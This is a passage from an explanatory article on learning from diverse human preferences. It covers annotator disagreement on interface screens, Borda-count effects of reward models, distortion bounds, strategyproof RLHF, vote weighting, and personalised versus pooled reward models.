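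Agreement depended on the kind of screen, reaching 72% for forms, where the layout is fairly constrained, but only 54% to 57% for media players, camera screens, login screens and pages of terms. The participants also used the scale differently. One called the winner "much better" in 0.2% of pairs and another in 94%, so a provider can't treat one person's "much better" as equal to another's.

### Taste or error?

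A kappa of 0.25 could mean that people have different tastes or that they make mistakes. Suppose everyone has the same taste, but each person picks the better screen only 75% of the time. Two people then agree in 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but 75% of people prefer one screen in each pair and 25% prefer the other. Two people again agree in 62.5% of pairs.

As Krea argued, pooling votes cancels out errors but not differences in taste. Asking people again can help distinguish errors from taste. Thirteen of the participants explained their choices on the 106 most contested pairs, where the vote had been 10 to 10 or 11 to 9. They could change their answers but kept 92.7% of them. This suggests that the choices were mostly taste, although the figure is inflated because participants saw their earlier answers first. Peng and colleagues also report that some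 people changed their choices when contested or similar pairs came up again.

The written reasons are further evidence of taste. In *DesignPref*, Peng and colleagues had GPT-5 group them, and four disagreements recurred:

- whether a screen should show a few options or many
- whether it should be light and neutral or dark and saturated
- whether decorative pictures add warmth or get in the way
- whether one main button should dominate, or more features should be visible

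People also prioritized the same concerns differently. Two participants who both liked pictures disagreed on whether readability or polish mattered more. Some of these priorities were fairly stable. When the researchers split the screens into two random halves and scored each person's explanations separately for each half, the scores for readability versus polish had a correlation of 0.92 between the halves. For light versus dark themes, the correlation was only 0.53, based on about seven people. These correlations describe how people explain their choices, and the explanations may be more consistent than the choices themselves.

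### Personal models against pooled ones

If people have stable tastes, a model trained on one person's choices should predict that person better than a model trained on everyone's. Peng and colleagues tested this with UIClip, the model that scores screenshots in Apple's study. They trained it on 60% of the judgements and tested it on screens left out of training.

| Training data | Choices predicted correctly |
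|---|---|
| None of these judgements | 55.1% |
| 360 judgements from a mix of people | 56.7% |
| All 7,200 training judgements | 57.5% |
| 360 judgements from the person being predicted | 60.2% |

The personal models used a twentieth of the data and still beat the fully pooled model, but only by 2.7 percentage points, or about 65 of the 2,400 test judgements. The pooled model was better at predicting the exact answer on the four-point scale (41.2%, compared with 34.4%). As the judge, GPT-5 scored 58.9% with eight examples of a person's own choices, 57.6% with eight examples of everyone's averaged choices, and 57.7% with no examples.

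Both kinds of model missed much of the taste that participants shared. Participants' choices matched the majority's in 66.9% of cases when they had a weak preference and 77.7% when they had a strong one. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would therefore predict about 70% of individual choices without any data about the individual. The pooled model predicted only 57.5%, so a better model of shared taste could improve accuracy more than personalisation did.

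The follow-up supports this. Its method predicts a new user's choice from what earlier participants chose in visually similar pairs. All earlier participants start with equal weight. The new user then judges up to eight pairs, and the software raises the weight of people who would probably have given the same answers. For example, suppose there are only two earlier participants, Clara and Daniel, and the probability of choosing a dark screen is 80% for Clara and 40% for Daniel. If the new user chooses the dark screen, Clara's weight rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. The software picks each pair to reveal as much as possible about whom the new user resembles.

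The method correctly predicted 61.1% of a new user's choices with no earlier choices from that user, and 62.1% with eight. Most of its advantage over UIClip (56.5% in this test) therefore came from using the earlier participants' judgements well, and only about one percentage point came from the new user's own choices.

Peng and colleagues then tried the method on 12 new users. Each described their taste in writing, judged eight pairs and compared screens from four systems. The first system used no information about the user, the second gave GPT-5.2 the written description, and the third also had an AI judge use that description to pick the best of 16 screens. The fourth used the new method to pick from the same 16 screens. It won 60.4% of its comparisons, while the others won 41.3%, 47.5% and 50.9%.

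This result is useful for a product, because eight choices take only two or three minutes. But the study didn't test a version that picked screens by weighting the earlier participants' judgements equally. Judging by the prediction test, it might have done nearly as well, so the win rate isn't good evidence that the eight choices were responsible for the wins.

### How a style that nobody loves can win

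Prediction accuracy also doesn't measure what people lose when a provider trains one model for everyone. Suppose the website company's users form three equal groups. One loves bold colours, one loves large photographs and one loves plain text. Each group values its own style at 10 and the other two at 0. Everyone values a neutral template at 3.

The neutral page beats a bold one two to one, because only the users who love bold colours choose the bold page and the other two groups choose the neutral one. It beats photographs and plain text by the same margin. Any two distinctive styles tie, because each wins its own group and the third group has no preference between them. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these results exactly if the three distinctive styles have the same score and the neutral page's score is ln 2, or about 0.69, higher.

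| What users get | Average value |
|---|---|
| The neutral page for everyone | 3 |
| Any one of the three styles for everyone | 3.33 |
| Each group's own style | 10 |

The reward model scores the neutral page highest, although it has the lowest average value of the three options in the table. Training then makes the problem worse. With a training penalty β of 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to produce each of the four pages ends up producing the neutral page 99.7% of the time, because training multiplies that page's odds against each style by exp(0.69/0.1), or about 1,000. This is a mathematical version of Krea's complaint that mixed preferences make nobody happy.

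The votes also can't measure how bad the result is. Users would cast the same votes whether they valued the neutral page at 9.9, which would make serving it to everyone almost perfect, or at 0.1, which would make any one of the styles 33 times better on average.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied this problem in general in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the group a user belongs to, the user's mood, or the instructions an annotator received.

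Their main theorem describes what a reward model learns when there is hidden context. It assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of outputs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any score. Under those conditions, Bradley–Terry training ranks outputs by Borda count, an output's average chance of beating the others. In the example, the neutral page beats the other three 67% of the time on average, while each style averages 44%.

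The Borda count, an old voting rule, has a well-known weakness: the winner can depend on which losing options were on the ballot. Suppose 60 of 100 users like a bold page best, a plain page second and a cluttered page least. The other 40 like the plain page best, then the cluttered one, then the bold one. If users compare only the bold and plain pages, the bold page wins with 60% of the votes. If the cluttered page is included, the bold page still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the plain page averages 70%, because it wins 40% against the bold page and 100% against the cluttered one. The reward model now scores the plain page higher, although no user has changed their mind. A provider can therefore change which style wins by changing which pages it shows to annotators.

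Small groups with strong needs can also be outvoted. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to American colleges and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If the information is worth 10 to the poorest 20% of students and −1 to the other 80%, whose time it wastes, mentioning it has an average value of 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, but 80% of students would vote against it.

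Better statistics can't fully solve this. When people always choose the output they value more, their choices don't show how much more they value it. The researchers prove that, in this case, no method that deterministically computes scores from comparisons alone can always rank outputs by their average value, even with unlimited data.

### Distortion: how much value can be lost

How much average value this can cost is the subject of work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define a method's distortion as

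distortion = best achievable average value / average value of the trained model

in the worst case over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the value that a single model could have given them.

They assume that each user values every output between 0 and 1, and that users sometimes choose the output they like less. A user's chance of choosing page A over page B is

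P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(u_A − u_B)))

where u_A and u_B are that user's own values and s measures how reliably choices follow them. (The paper's symbol for s is β, but it is unrelated to the β in the training penalty.) The formula is the Bradley–Terry model applied to one person at a time instead of to the whole population.

Such mistakes are useful because people make more of them when they care less, so the votes partly reflect how strongly people feel. If we divide the three groups' values by 10 and set s to 4.6, a user picks a page worth 0 over a page worth 1 only 1% of the time. The neutral page now gets 55% of the votes against each style instead of 67%, because the groups that only mildly prefer it often choose the other page. If the neutral page were worth 2 out of 10 instead of 3, it would lose with 48%. When it is worth 3, the votes still don't reflect intensity enough to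 put the pages in the right order.

The main theorem sets a limit on what any method can achieve. If each user provides one comparison and there are many possible outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

When s is 4.6, the limit is about 2.34, so in the worst case users get 43% of the best achievable average. The limit rises with s because people who choose more reliably reveal less about how much they care.

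Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a mix of outputs that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. Standard RLHF and DPO have worse guarantees. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, their distortion is at most the square of the figure above, or about 5.5 when s is 4.6. When the model may move only so far, their distortion can grow exponentially with s, and it has no upper bound if some pairs of outputs appear together much more often than others.

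The exponential case arises when users mostly compare outputs that the model rarely produces. A reward model then fits those comparisons well but can misrank the outputs the model usually produces. Providers therefore have another reason to worry about old feedback from applications, which covers pages made by earlier models. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared outputs come from the starting model.

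They also point out that Arena's leaderboard combines votes the same way RLHF does. The model ranked first could therefore be several times less useful on average than one ranked below it, although their theorems only show that this is possible.

These are worst cases, and a distortion of 2.34 might rarely occur in practice. But in the three-group example, even Nash learning would choose the neutral page, because that page beats every other. The distortion is only 3.33/3, or 1.11, because the definition compares the result with the best single model for everyone. It doesn't count the much larger gain from giving each group its own style.

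### When people have a reason to vote dishonestly

The Borda count also rewards lying. In the example with the bold, plain and cluttered pages, the plain page won with an average of 70%, although 60 users preferred the bold one. If 21 of those 60 users falsely say they prefer the cluttered page to the plain one, the plain page's average falls to (40 + 79)/2 = 59.5%, and the bold page wins with 60%.

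Application builders could have similar motives. A company that wants the provider's next model to produce bold pages gains by exaggerating its dislike of the strongest alternative. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examine whether training can remove this incentive. They call a method strategyproof if no labeller can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report.

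They prove that two existing methods for learning from diverse people aren't strategyproof. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care intensely about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

Strategyproof methods have a serious drawback of their own. With k labellers, any such method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average value. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. If a provider with ten customers always followed the same one, nobody could gain by lying, but the other nine might hate the result.

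Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the model can set the average level of each feature independently. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately, takes the median for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data.

A median is hard to manipulate. If five customers want margins of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 40 pixels, the mean is 18.4 and the median is 14. If the last customer claims to want 400, the mean jumps to 90.4 but the median stays at 14. With the researchers' method, labellers can gain less by lying as each provides more comparisons. The result also approaches the best achievable average as both the number of labellers and the data from each one grow.

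Page style probably doesn't meet these assumptions, because a designer can't add more pictures and options to a small screen and also add more empty space. A median also ignores how strongly people feel, which was the original problem with votes. The paper is purely theoretical and has no data on how often labellers lie, so a provider would first want to know whether its own labellers lie enough to justify the trade-off.

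### Counting votes, users, customers or revenue

Even when everyone is honest, the provider has to decide how much each person's judgement counts. Standard training gives every comparison the same weight, so users contribute in proportion to how much data they provide, as Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) note about their own pooled training in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*.

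Suppose a provider has three customers and wants to know whether its model should produce bold or plain pages by default.

| Customer | Votes | End users | Yearly revenue | Users who prefer bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website company | 70,000 | 20,000 | $2 million | 80% |
| Bank | 10,000 | 70,000 | $3 million | 30% |
| Legal publisher | 20,000 | 10,000 | $5 million | 40% |

Bold wins with 67% if every vote counts equally and ties if every customer does. It loses with 45% if votes are weighted by revenue and with 41% if every end user counts equally. The Bradley–Terry score difference in favour of bold ranges from 0.71 to −0.36, so the provider would train noticeably different models on the same opinions.

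Counting by end user comes closest to maximising how many people like the result. Counting by customer keeps one large company from deciding for all the small ones. Weighting by revenue reflects what the provider stands to lose if a customer leaves. Counting by vote is the default if nobody makes a decision, but it is the hardest to justify, because the number of votes mostly reflects who installed a feedback button and who was allowed to share logs.

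Changing the weights is technically easy. To count end users equally, the provider can divide the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons from that user. But the provider must know who made each comparison, and some providers, such as Google, deliberately separate shared logs from the customer's account. Giving more weight to small customers also magnifies noise. If a customer with only 50 comparisons counts for a third of the result, the estimate of its users' preference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. And if every account counts equally, a dishonest user can gain influence by opening more accounts.

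Weighting can't help people who provide no data. A law firm that withholds its logs has zero weight whether the provider counts votes equally or weights them by revenue. Meta's 3% cap on each character's share of its training conversations limits the largest contributors but doesn't add data from the missing ones.

### Serving more than one taste

In the three-group example, the best weighting of one shared model achieves an average of 3.33, while separate styles achieve 10. Giving groups different outputs therefore helps more than reweighting a shared model, and providers and application builders have several ways to do it.

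**A reward model for each customer.** The website company could train a reward model on its own users' choices and use it to pick the best of several pages. The bank's preferences then wouldn't affect the bakers' pages, and the company wouldn't have to share its data with competitors. But its users may disagree with one another as much as Peng and colleagues' participants did. Training a model for each person is expensive. The participants in *DesignPref* judged 600 pairs each, which took 2.5 to 4 hours of active work, according to the follow-up. At the study's rate of $15.55 an hour, that is about $39 to $62 a person. A professional designer who uses the product every day might find this worthwhile, but a baker who needs one website would not. If the company picks the best of 16 pages, it also has to pay to generate all 16.

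**Predicting a new user from earlier ones.** Eight choices are much easier to collect than 600, and several research groups have developed methods that need only a few. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) learns a set of basic reward functions from earlier users, then estimates from a few examples how much a new user cares about each. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also adapts a reward model to new users from a few examples. There is often little data on each user. The paper uses PRISM, a dataset of people from many countries rating chatbots' answers, and the users it kept after filtering had an average of six conversations each.

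The application builder also needs earlier users who judged the same or very similar outputs. Peng and colleagues showed everyone the same 600 pairs, but in a real product each user sees different pages. A new version of the model may also produce pages unlike the ones earlier users judged.

**Different answers for different groups.** A provider can also train one model that takes account of each user's groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the work on distortion to such models. Its method needs only one comparison from each user, and the groups may overlap, so a user can count as both a baker and a beginner. With enough data, the method matches the best possible distortion limit for every group at once. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite and the model is free to produce it, that group's distortion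 approaches 1.

The researchers tested the method on comparisons simulated from 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees. They used six overlapping groups, based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning, which learned a single answer for the whole population. The Nash learning result was worse than serving the four coffees at random, which had a distortion of 1.12.

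The groups have to predict taste, so grouping users by age won't help if age is unrelated to taste in web pages. Small groups also need a lot of data. Measuring the preferences of a group that makes up 1% of users takes roughly 100 times as many comparisons in total as measuring the whole population's preferences to the same accuracy.

**Modelling the spread of opinion.** Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a distribution instead of a single score. In one version, each output has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the model learns them from the probability that one output beats another:

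P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ is a sign that people disagree about that output for reasons the model can't see.

They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged chatbot answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The method detected the mixture without labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. Differences between the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on the mixed data, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each half separately. They then scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, to avoid answers that some judges would strongly dislike. With another version of the method, this scoring rated a harmful answer above a safe one 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on helpfulness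 fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

Such caution makes sense for safety but is a poor rule for style. In the three-group example, the low end of each distinctive style's distribution is 0, while the neutral page has a value of 3 for everyone, so a cautious model would favor the neutral page even more strongly than voting does. For style, a wide spread is more useful as a warning that a single default will disappoint many people, and the application could then show two different pages.

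**Style as a setting.** The simplest solution is to ask users which style they want. A menu with "bold", "photographs" and "plain text" would give each group in the example its full value of 10 without a reward model for each user. The provider only has to keep the model capable of all three styles, which takes some care because training tends to remove variety.

People can't always describe what they want. In the test with 12 new users, some who had asked for minimal screens chose denser ones when the extra information made browsing easier, and some who had asked for expressive screens rejected those with weak contrast. The screens were less popular when GPT-5.2 worked from users' written descriptions than when they were selected using those users' choices and earlier participants' judgements. Many users never open a settings menu, so the provider still has to choose a default.

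### When pooling is the better choice

Some disagreement about taste is noise, so Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the diversity of taste is "not noise to average away" is too strong as a general rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks outputs by their average value if hidden context affects all outputs alike. This means that each output's value to a judge equals its average value plus a random deviation, and that the deviations are independent and identically distributed across outputs (with a mild condition on the distribution's shape). Tired or hurried annotators might roughly fit this description. The three groups don't, because their opinions vary greatly on the distinctive styles and not at all on the neutral page.

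Some aesthetic judgements are also much more uniform than those in *DesignPref*. When annotators compared pairs in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92. These figures aren't directly comparable with a kappa for single choices, because a ranking combines many judgements and averages out some of the errors. But they suggest that a pooled ranking can represent a group of judges well.

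Excluding a few careless annotators won't necessarily remove the noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined how consistent individual annotators were with themselves in the PluriHarms dataset. Most were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no clear division between good and bad annotators. A provider would therefore usually do better to collect more judgements than to try to identify bad annotators.

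The best evidence for pooling people's preferences comes from Eldagla and colleagues. They split each person's reward into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, then measured what the deviation added. They used the PRISM dataset and data from 200 Community Alignment users who had each judged at least 50 pairs, with a median of 225. The shared part predicted unseen choices 3 percentage points better than the original reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

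Adapting to new users didn't help either. With five choices from a new user, the personalised model was 1.2 points less accurate than the shared one, because it learned chance patterns in a tiny sample. Even with up to 50 choices, it never did better than the shared model. The method could find personal tastes when they differed enough. When the researchers created artificial users with strongly opposed tastes, personal models predicted 91% of choices and a shared one only 52%.

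The people in those datasets may still have had individual tastes. The researchers used one reward model's internal representation of the answers, which may leave out what people disagreed about, and they acknowledge that they could have missed weaker preferences. Text answers also differ from screens, where a dark background is immediately obvious. But the result is a good reason to test personalisation against a well-trained shared model before paying for it.

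Formatting errors can distort such tests. Eldagla and colleagues got much lower accuracy from LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, than its developers had reported. They traced the difference to an error in the published code, which formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen answers as normal text. A model could identify the chosen answer by its lack of brackets, without learning anyone's taste.

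The website company could sensibly start by showing some bakers the same pair of pages twice, a few weeks apart, without showing them their earlier answers. If the bakers often contradict themselves, the company needs more votes for its shared model. If they stick to their choices but disagree with one another, the company should offer different bakers different pages.
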